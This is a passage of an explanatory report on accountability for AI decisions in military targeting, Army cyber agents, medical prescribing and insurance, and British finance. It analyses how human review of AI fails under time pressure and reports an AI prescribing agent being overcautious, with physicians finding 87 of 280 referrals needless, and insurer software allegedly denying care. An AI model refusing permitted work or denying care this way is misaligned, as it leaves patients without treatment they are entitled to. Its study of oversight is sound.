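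In March, by contrast, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had called the initial speculation about AI wrong. Both accounts could be true. If staff expected the software to perform a check that it did not, the mistake was human, but the staff may be less responsible for it than whoever should have told them what Maven could do.

No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them. It is unclear whether commanders asked for an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. A slower review might not have caught the error, since confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high at every stage. Nothing published so far suggests that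 an AI system decided on its own to attack.

The Pentagon's report could resolve some of these questions. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). In October, officials were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

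A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and one other. Its report is not binding, and prosecutors would still have to prove what an individual defendant knew.

### Limits and approval levels set in advance

Commanders who will have little time during an attack can make some decisions in advance, such as what a system may attack, where and for how long. Ukraine's Octopus drone, for example, can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. A commander might let it do so within ten kilometres of a power station for the next six hours, and only against objects that fly like attack drones. The commander can think carefully about those limits beforehand and explain them later.

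The limits a commander sets will sometimes be wrong for the situation. For example, a drone could approach from eleven kilometres away and hit a village outside the zone. If the commander widens the zone to cover the village, it may also include the route of a rescue helicopter. A short time limit reduces the risk that conditions change before it expires, but the commander has to renew it more often.

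A limit on the age of the evidence might have saved the school in Minab, but a limit on the type of target would not have, because the database listed the site as military. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, according to The Decoder. If the rule had required an image from the past three months before a strike on any building, the new image would have shown a playground and sports markings, though someone would still have had to look at it and recognise them. Every site would have needed a recent image, and some targets would have dropped out of the first day's attack.

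Limits can also be too permissive. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told members of Congress in September that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, a machine that causes that much harm is working within a human framework. The person who set the level should therefore answer for the harm, even if someone more junior approved the strike.

Another method is to require a more senior officer's approval as the expected harm increases. This can take less time than giving every target the same review. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets a day are isolated military sites that need five minutes of review each. Another 90 are near civilians and need half an hour, and ten could kill many people and need two hours. The total is 140 hours, which requires six approvers at all times. A uniform 15-minute review would require 11, and would give the most dangerous strikes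 only an eighth as much time. Senior officers still become a bottleneck if many difficult targets arrive together.

The weakness is that the level depends on an estimate made before the review. A site listed in the database as a naval facility would probably have gone into the five-minute group. The level should therefore also rise when the evidence is old or thin. If that moved 90 of the 900 routine targets to the half-hour review, the total would be about 178 hours and require eight approvers, still fewer than 11.

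### More reviewers, a pause and the power to abort

Extra reviewers help most when they do not all rely on the same information. If each of five reviewers independently catches half of the errors, only about 3 per cent get past all five. If all five read the same outdated database entry, they may catch no more than one reviewer would. Most of the people who checked the Minab site seem to have relied on the same outdated entry.

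Such reviewers can be useful without redoing the AI's work, because checking it can be much quicker. A planner might take an hour to assemble the case for striking a compound, while a reviewer could find the school's website in two minutes. The reviewer does have to look somewhere the software did not. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues instead that there is little point in having reviewers unless they redo the AI's work, which would leave little point in using the AI.

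Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, had shrunk from ten people to one before the strike, and no member of it reviewed the Minab site, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's reporting. In 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth had asked top commanders whether to cut the wider civilian-protection programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that they all told him to keep it, but he cut it anyway. By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it. A full team might also have missed the school, but Hegseth decided to do without one and can be held accountable for that decision.

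War on the Rocks argues that as AI takes over routine staff work, headquarters should cut most deeply among people who produce information and least among those with the expertise to challenge it. Cutting the civilian-harm team instead removed people with that expertise. The article also warns that a staff that no longer practises planning without machines may be unable to plan when the network fails.

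A commander can also wait. Jauhri reports that Shinghal, the Indian general, told the February summit about a senior commander in "a recent high-tempo military operation" whose system recommended an immediate strike. The system gave a high probability that the target was correct, and the commander had seconds to decide. He paused and asked what the system might have missed. Enemy troops were in the area, but civilians had just begun to evacuate and the data did not yet include them. He stopped the strike, and the mission succeeded later.

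Shinghal did not identify the operation, so outsiders cannot check the story or find out how the commander learned of the evacuation. That detail matters because a pause helps only if new information can arrive during it. The story also ended well, and generals are less likely to give speeches about an officer who paused and let a missile launcher escape.

A better-documented case came up at the September hearing in Congress. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the man's face, but a commander looking at a list of targets usually has no comparable information.

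How much is lost by pausing depends mostly on whether the target can move. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a building will still be there the next day. Planners might reply that on the first day of a war, the enemy will move people and equipment out of the buildings once the attack begins. That is a good reason to hit some sites at once, but it hardly applies to all 1,000.

Finally, a commander may be able to stop a strike after ordering it. The weapon must be able to receive a command in flight, someone must still be watching, and any news that would change the decision must arrive in time. The command also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam or trace. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and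 that Ukrainian commanders concluded it had guided itself. If it had no antenna, nobody could have called it off after launch.

### Whether human review loses to a faster enemy

All of these methods take time, and some writers think that armies will not have it. The argument in The Cipher Brief's article on machine speed runs roughly as follows:

1. An enemy that lets its machines decide can act in seconds.
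2. An army that waits for a person to approve each action takes minutes or longer.
3. In some kinds of fighting, the slower side loses.
4. So in those kinds of fighting, the army must let its machines act without approval.

The evidence for shorter decision times is best in cyber defence. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes two days to approve a fix may already have been breached.

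The article does not claim that the same conclusion holds for lethal force. Suppose an alarm is right 90 times in 100. If a cyber agent immediately disconnects every computer that sets off the alarm, then over 100 alarms it will stop 90 intrusions and cut off ten healthy computers, perhaps for an hour each. If a weapon fires at every target with the same reliability, ten strikes in 100 will hit something they should not have, and nobody can reverse them. Saving a few minutes easily justifies the risk of disconnecting a healthy computer, but it seldom justifies the risk of striking the wrong target.

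Not every case fits this division. Disconnecting the wrong computer can shut down a hospital, and Army Cyber Command attacks other people's networks as well as defending its own. The interceptor drone is a weapon, yet the case for letting it act alone is strong, because it aims at machines and a delay of seconds may kill people on the ground. A better test for each action is therefore how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what would happen if the army waited.

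The hardest case is a crewed launcher about to fire at a city, where a mistake would be fatal and a delay could be too. The argument for deciding quickly is strongest here, and the commander's best protection is to have settled beforehand what evidence is enough. That argument gives little support to approving 1,000 mostly fixed targets in a hurry. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of Bloomberg's report, the time for finalising those targets was short because the administration had chosen to order an overwhelming opening assault.

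### The board that decides what an agent may do alone

Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks enemy ones, has a governance board that decides which tasks an AI agent may do without a person checking. Lt Gen Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described the system at an Army conference in October, saying "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," according to the military reporter Ceder.

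The agents come from a task force that the command set up in April. Each has the same work role as a human staff member and starts with few permissions. The agents first worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and were later allowed into the Army's part of the military network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that human teams check the agents' work daily and retrain them when necessary. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed.

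Unlike a commander in the middle of an attack, a board has time to deliberate, and its members can explain why they let an agent work alone. Requiring the board's permission delays the deployment of useful agents. If a vendor changes the model, the board should probably withdraw its approval until someone has repeated the tests.

Daily checks will also become harder. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the work takes an officer a tenth as long as doing it, the officer needs 13 days to check what the agent did in two. The command will have to use many more people, check only a sample or limit how much the agents produce.

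So far the board has mainly considered routine tasks. The Army is also buying agents that would respond to attacks before a person could, but it has not decided which responses they may carry out alone. Its existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh. Before letting an agent act on those detections, the board would also need to know how often the system raises a false alarm.

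### What an approval button shows

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up the kill chain, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone really exercised judgment before a strike.

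The witnesses gave opinions, and Military Times's account of the hearing includes no measurement of how often military approvers catch errors. But their concern fits experiments on automation bias, in which people often accepted wrong advice even when they could examine the evidence. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not specify how much time that takes.

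Mysyshyn wanted tests to use realistic time pressure and to examine whether operators can interrupt a system. An army could do this fairly cheaply. In an exercise with 1,000 targets, it could include 20 that a careful officer should reject, such as a school on the site of an old barracks, and run the exercise at the pace planned for a real campaign. If the approvers stop 18 of the 20, the army has some evidence of control. If they stop three, senior officers know that approval catches few bad targets at that pace, and they will have to justify keeping that pace. They can instead slow the exercise until the approvers catch enough, and plan the campaign around that speed. The Nellis trial brought the software and the officers together, but the published results cover the speed and quality of the plans, not how many bad plans the officers caught.

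The people who buy the software need a similar measurement. According to Air University, Hegseth told the office that now leads Agent Network to report at least monthly on how fast it was deploying AI. A monthly count of the errors users found would let commanders weigh the speed of deployment against those errors.

Exercises cannot replace evidence from real strikes. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of the thousands of strikes it had carried out, and Klasing proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual civilian casualty reports whether AI was involved. Both would require someone to collect the data, but in May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had stopped funding its platform for managing data on civilian harm and that the senior committee responsible for the subject had stopped meeting.

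## Who answers for AI decisions in healthcare

A patient injured by medical treatment can usually sue the people responsible in an ordinary court, which the families in Minab probably cannot do. The claim is normally for malpractice, meaning negligence by a health professional. Courts judge malpractice by what a clinician did, so the law works fairly well when an AI agent drafts a decision for a doctor to sign, but less well when no doctor made the decision.

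### The standard of care

In the United States, where state law governs most malpractice claims, a patient has to prove the usual elements of negligence. The clinician's duty of care normally begins when they agree to treat the patient, and they breach it if their conduct falls below the standard of care.

The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Jurors rarely know what that is, so each side calls clinicians as expert witnesses. A bad outcome alone does not prove that a clinician fell below the standard, because a patient can react badly to a correctly prescribed drug.

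The standard changes as medical practice changes. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, says that a physician who carelessly follows a flawed AI recommendation can be liable, much as if they had misread a test. But once a tool is accurate and widely used, a physician may also be liable for ignoring it. Iong worries that doctors will defer to the software against their own judgement because a court will know in hindsight what the software got right. This fear seems reasonable, since the mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct AI.

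A hospital answers for its employees' malpractice and for its own carelessness, for example in choosing equipment, though an insurer usually pays. In the US, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and licensing boards consult, records payments made on behalf of a named clinician but not those made only on behalf of a company. If a company settles a claim over an AI agent and no clinician is named, the patient may receive the same money, but licensing boards will have no entry prompting them to look into what went wrong.

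### One wrong renewal under three arrangements

Suppose a 70-year-old man takes spironolactone and lisinopril for heart failure. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, so doctors order regular blood tests. His latest test showed too much potassium, and his clinic left a message telling him to stop the spironolactone, but he never heard it. When an AI agent asks about recent tests, he answers truthfully that he had one three weeks ago and has heard nothing since. The agent renews the spironolactone for 90 days. Ten days later his heartbeat becomes dangerously irregular. He survives but has losses of $200,000.

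Both drugs were on the original list of 192 that Utah allowed Doctronic's agent to renew. The state did not require the agent to have access to the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered adding that requirement and looked at how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The comparison matters in court because the standard of care depends on what competent clinicians do. If they often renew a drug without seeing the record, it is harder to call the same conduct careless.

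If the agent drafts the renewal and a physician signs it, the physician answers for the decision. The man's expert would probably testify that a competent physician would have wanted to see the potassium result before renewing this combination. Saying that the agent's summary looked complete would be a poor defence, even though experiments on automation bias suggest that many physicians would have signed. The physician's employer is liable too. The manufacturer is harder to hold liable, because it will argue that a trained professional approved the renewal.

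If physicians only review a sample of decisions after the agent has acted, probably none of them owed the man a duty, since none saw his case. He would have to claim that the company running the agent was careless in letting it renew this combination, or in checking so little of its work. Suppose the agent makes this kind of mistake in two of every 1,000 renewals and handles 1,000 a month. Physicians who review 5 per cent at random will find one such mistake about every ten months, after roughly 20 patients have received the wrong drug. An expert could reasonably say that the company should have reviewed the riskiest combinations more often.

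If the agent acts alone, there is no clinician's decision to compare with the standard of care. The man could still argue that the company was careless to run the agent unsupervised. He could also ask the court to treat the agent's conduct as if it were a physician's, but courts have yet to settle whether they will. Iong notes that some legal theorists would go further and hold that a hospital can never delegate to a machine its duty to provide safe care.

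| Arrangement | Clinician | Hospital or company running the agent | Manufacturer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician signs | Answers for signing without the blood result | Pays for its employee's malpractice | Can point to the physician's decision | Pays under the physician's or employer's policy |
| Physician samples | Probably not liable for cases nobody reviewed | Answers for the agent's limits and the size of the sample | Liable if the man proves a defect | Pays under the organisation's policy |
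| Agent acts alone | No clinician decided | Answers for running the agent unsupervised | Liable if the man proves a defect | Pays only if the policy covers decisions made without a clinician |

In all three arrangements, the clinic that left the message may be liable for not making sure he received it. The pharmacist may share the blame if the pharmacy's records listed both drugs. So several people can answer for this mistake even when the agent acts alone, but in that case no person decided on the renewal.

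Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That standard affects what the insurer will pay for, but courts do not have to adopt it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found Utah's contract with the company unclear about the company's accountability if the agent's errors injure patients. Such agreements can include restitution to users, according to National Law Review. Doctronic's agreement leaves patients with whatever remedies they already had, while the company promises to cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division.

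Patients may also struggle to obtain evidence. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts the agent from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The man might have to sue before he could read the company's log of the agent's decisions.

### Where medical regulators stand

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians, adopted a report on AI in April 2024. The report holds that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI and should be able to give a reason for following or departing from its advice. It treats failing to apply human judgement to AI output as a breach of professional duty. The federation cannot discipline physicians, but its member boards can. Later that year Ahpra, which regulates health professions in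 Australia, issued similar guidance.

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited the federation's report to support cooperation between companies and regulators, then argued that routine renewals need less regulatory scrutiny because they carry less risk. But the federation's principle assumes that a physician receives the AI's output and can judge it. That is true while a physician signs each renewal. Once the agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, a board that applied the principle strictly would have to oppose the arrangement or discipline a physician who did not make the decision.

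The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the suspension of Doctronic's pilot in an April 2026 letter, arguing that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, adjusting doses and watching for side effects and new interactions. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's agent does ask about side effects, so Aaron's objection is to the agent judging the answers. The agent also cannot examine patients. A speaker quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that, unlike a pharmacist, it cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril.

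Physicians' organisations have a professional interest in keeping prescribing for physicians, but that does not answer these points. A better reply is that clinicians also renew many prescriptions without an examination and, according to Doctronic's proposal, often without any contact with the patient. If so, the board was comparing the agent with careful practice, while the company was comparing it with common practice. Malpractice law usually gives great weight to common practice, but courts can find a common practice careless.

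The board did not have to approve the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry. The director of the state's licensing division signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025. A state cannot waive federal law. But according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

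TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI itself. A board could then suspend an agent's licence as it suspends a doctor's, but it would still need to question someone at the company.

### What the Utah trial has found

Besides the list of drugs and the staged physician checks, Utah's agreement requires the company to tell patients, before the agent starts, that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and they can renew a drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician. The agreement was for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

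The company's main evidence beforehand was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. The study does not show how well the AI decides whether someone should keep taking a drug for years, which is a different task.

The state published results for renewals after five months. For every 1,000 requests, TechTarget's percentages work out as follows:

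| The agent's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Passed the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 thought the agent too cautious |

Many of the 65 renewals might have been harmless, but the renewal for the man with too much potassium would have been among them if his reviewer had been careful. The 87 also matter, because these patients had to wait for a physician who then saw no need for the delay. The state's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

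Human Progress relays a higher figure of 97 per cent, which is the share of proposed renewals that at least one of two physicians agreed with. This looser measure probably explains why Doctronic's advertised agreement rate is higher than the state's. If each physician had independently objected to 9 per cent of proposals, both would have objected to fewer than one in 100. Both apparently objected to about three in 100, which suggests that certain cases worried them both. The stricter figure is more useful to a patient, because a single well-founded objection is a good reason to wait for a blood test.

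Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The company rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most.

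By September the agent had completed fewer than 600 renewals, too few to show that it is safe. Even 600 renewals without a serious incident would be compatible with a true rate of serious incidents as high as one in 200. More importantly, physicians were still approving each renewal, so the record reflects the combined performance of the agent and the physician.

In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicted in its abstract that the pilot would swiftly become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. This has not happened swiftly, and the delay has probably protected patients. But it also means nobody has yet tested the arrangement that raises the hardest questions about responsibility.

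### When an insurer's software refuses to pay

An insurer that refuses to cover treatment does not prescribe anything, and its reviewers usually have no relationship with the patient. Patients therefore sue mainly under the insurance contract, and regulators rely more on insurance rules than on medical discipline. Insurers also save money by refusing, at least in the short run. Requiring a person to make the decision is meant to counter this incentive as well as the software's errors.

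The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer cut off payment based on the program's estimates and overrode the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program only guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

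The plaintiffs claim that the program has an error rate of over 90 per cent, because that share of appealed refusals was reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, which don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. But an insurer that expects so few appeals has little financial reason to correct its mistakes.

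In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken that promise even where the refusal was medically correct. The ruling did not settle who or what had made the decisions, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. Separately, federal rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review the decision before a private Medicare plan refuses coverage on medical grounds.

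California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law does not cover many plans governed by federal law, including employers' self-funded plans.

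Neither rule sets a minimum time for the review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Doctors working at that speed would satisfy a rule that required only a physician's signature, but could hardly meet SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's history. A regulator would need the insurer's records to check whether they had met it.

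WISeR, a federal trial in traditional Medicare, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some nerve-stimulator implants and knee operations for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can decide to refuse a request. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a business that earns more when it refuses requests. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit requests, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

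The treating doctor may still have to answer for what happens after an insurer refuses to cover treatment. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a patient lost her leg after California's public insurance programme approved a shorter hospital stay than her doctor had requested. The appeal court decided for the state, saying that a doctor who accepts an insurer's limits without protest, against their own medical judgement, cannot blame the insurer for the consequences. It added that insurers can also be liable if a badly designed review process leads to harm. When an AI-assisted insurer refuses coverage, the doctor should therefore probably appeal, although the insurer does not pay for the time this takes.

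These coverage rules require a person to review refusals, where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, a physician also reviews cases where the agent declines to renew a drug, but approved renewals go straight to the pharmacy. Physicians should see the refusals, because going without a drug can be dangerous. But an approval can also injure a patient, so the argument for checking an insurer's refusals applies equally to risky approvals in the pilot.

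### What clinicians expect to answer for

Clinicians may act as though they will be held responsible for every mistake, regardless of the law. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Participants expected to hand over tasks such as scheduling, referrals and documentation to AI agents while remaining responsible for the results.

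Physicians talked mostly about answering for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about having to notice and deal with mistakes. One nurse said that after an error "the patient isn't going to talk to the AI about it" and would come to the staff, even if the staff had not made the decision. The responsibility she describes is closer to Kiener's duty to answer without fault than to blame. The nurse may owe the patient an explanation and prompt help, but that does not mean she should lose her licence.

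Participants also expected that checking the agent's work would use up some of the time it saved. One nurse said she might never feel finished, because the system would keep running after her shift. If a hospital counts the hours its agent saves but not the hours its staff spend checking, it will probably employ too few people to check properly. Mache and colleagues conclude that clinicians cannot reasonably bear full responsibility for actions they cannot observe, understand or interrupt.

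The study covers only what these 25 people expected, so it cannot show what happens in hospitals that use agents. Most had no experience of such systems at work. They volunteered, some through colleagues, so people with strong views on AI may be over-represented. Each interview lasted only 30 to 45 minutes and began with a briefing on what agentic AI is, which may have shaped the answers. German law and hospital organisation also differ from those elsewhere.

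The expectation may be a rule that clinicians learned for tools and now apply to agents. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm about AI that only interprets heart recordings. They too wanted AI to support physicians rather than replace them, and some insisted that clinicians keep the final responsibility. That rule is fair when the clinician reads a recording and can disagree with the software, but much less fair when an agent has already acted.

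### Dividing liability by autonomy

Iong, a legal scholar at the University of Macau, proposes shifting primary liability from the physician to the hospital or company that deploys the AI as the system becomes more autonomous. With partly autonomous AI, the treating physician would stay primarily liable for the clinical decision, but could defend it by showing that they used the AI properly. With fully autonomous AI, the hospital or company would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for harm even if it was not careless. The law would require or encourage it to carry insurance. Developers would remain liable for defects, and might also have a duty to monitor their systems after sale and step in if they become dangerous.

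The man with the irregular heartbeat would benefit most if the agent had acted alone, because he would no longer have to prove that the company tested the agent badly or set the wrong limits. The reasons for making employers pay for their staff's mistakes also apply to the company.

The weakest part of the proposal is the line it draws between fully autonomous and supervised systems. If a physician samples 5 per cent of renewals, the system is neither fully autonomous nor properly supervised. A company could also avoid strict liability by paying a physician to approve 300 renewals an hour. The physician would then be a moral crumple zone, primarily liable for decisions they had 12 seconds to consider. A court could prevent this by treating the system as fully autonomous if the physician lacked the time or information to catch the mistake.

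Iong acknowledges the objection that strict liability may discourage hospitals from using AI or make them spend too much on monitoring it. How serious this is depends on how often the agent causes harm. Becker's reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If one renewal in 100,000 causes a loss of $200,000, the company needs $2 from each renewal to cover it. If the rate is one in 5,000, it needs $40, which is more than the $39 it charges for a video visit with a physician. Strict liability would then remove the agent's price advantage, which is probably the right result for an agent that dangerous.

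But the comparison with the physician is not quite fair, because physicians pay only when they are careless, while the company would pay for every injury its agent caused. An agent as safe as a physician would therefore cost more to insure, and patients might lose access to it for no medical reason. This matters in Utah, where all but five counties have areas short of primary care physicians, according to Doctronic's proposal. The company would also pay for harmful renewals but rarely for harm to patients it turned away, which would give it a reason to make the agent even more cautious.

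Under strict liability, the man still has to prove that the renewal caused his irregular heartbeat, which heart failure could also have caused. If he sues the developer, he also has to prove a defect, which Iong notes is difficult when a system has changed since its sale. A right to see the agent's log would help him prove both.

The law would also have to define which injuries count. Every drug harms some patients even when the prescription is correct, and a company that paid for all of those injuries would be insuring the drug as well as the decision. Sweden's patient insurance has a workable limit. It requires no proof of carelessness, but it generally covers treatment injuries only if an experienced specialist could have avoided them. Under that test, the man would recover his $200,000 because a specialist would have looked up his potassium level, but a patient who had a rare reaction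 to a drug the agent had rightly renewed would not be compensated.

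## Named managers and regulated firms in finance

British financial regulation requires a bank to tell its regulators, before anything goes wrong, which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. In a malpractice claim, by contrast, the search for who was at fault begins after a patient has been injured. If a bank's AI agent sends customers' money to the wrong place, the regulators already know which senior person is responsible for that part of the business, though they still have to find out whether that person did anything wrong.

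### A name for every part of a bank

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms, although it has generally excluded payment companies that are not banks. Parliament created it after the 2008 crisis and the rate-rigging scandals. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

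The people who run a bank, such as its chief executive and chief operations officer, need the regulators' approval before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities listing the areas they answer for, and the bank keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so that every area has a named manager. The bank must also certify each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm, including those who approve trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

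The regulators simplified the regime in April 2026 but kept strong individual accountability, according to TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the Treasury also plans to remove many of the certification rules from statute and let the regulators write their own.

A manager does not break the rules just by being in charge when something fails. To punish her for failing in this duty, the regulator has to prove three things:

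1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. She was responsible for managing the activity in which it happened.
3. She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect. There is no fixed list of reasonable steps. The regulator looks at what the manager knew or should have known, whom she delegated to, how she supervised them and what she did about warnings. It is supposed to judge her by what she could have known at the time.

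The closest precedent is the case of TSB, a bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, but it took them until April 2023, five years after the move, to fine its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had outsourced the running of the platform to a sister company, but Abarca was still responsible for making sure that TSB properly checked that company's assurances that it was ready, and he had not done so.

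### What the manager of a payment agent would have to show

Suppose the bank's agent, which misread the decimal point on a builder's invoice, makes the same mistake with other customers' invoices. Before launch, the bank tested the agent on 10,000 old invoices and it misread one. In May the provider updates the model, and nobody repeats the test. The new version misreads one invoice in 500. Over the summer it pays 50,000 invoices and overpays 100 of them by £18,000 each. The chief operations officer's statement of responsibilities covers payments.

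The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, would first have to establish that the bank had committed a breach. A hundred mistakes are not automatically a breach, but the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the FCA could also argue that the bank had not controlled its affairs responsibly.

Once an investigation starts, the chief operations officer's best protection is evidence of what she did, although the law does not require her to prove anything. She would not have to show that she understood every calculation in the model, which even its developers do not, but she would want to produce the test results she saw before launch and her reasons for letting the agent pay £20,000 without human approval. Investigators would also want to know which reports she asked for, whether complaints reached her and how quickly someone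 could switch the agent off.

The update is her weakest point. Repeating the original test would have turned up about 20 misreadings instead of one, an increase that a junior analyst would have noticed. Anyone who runs an agent on another company's model should expect the model to change, and she could have required a new test each time it did, so it would be a weak defence to say, as she may, that nobody told her about the new version. If she had required the test and the head of payments had falsely reported that it was done, she would have a good defence, and the head of payments could face action instead.

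Her duty also continued after the launch. If two customers complained in June and she knew about it, letting the agent run until September would be hard to defend. If the complaints team blamed both customers for not reading the bank's messages, investigators would ask why she had not set up a way to notice two identical errors.

This standard suits AI agents better than a duty to review each decision, because it covers the arrangements a manager can realistically control. It also gives her a reason to put disagreements in writing. If the board refused to pay for repeated tests, a memo requesting them would help her and shift questions to the directors. Managers may collect documents just to protect themselves, so a regulator has to ask what they changed in response to each report.

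### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA published

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what AI would do. More than three-quarters of financial firms were already using it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for tests of how markets would cope with a shock caused by AI. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers need to understand about the systems they oversee.

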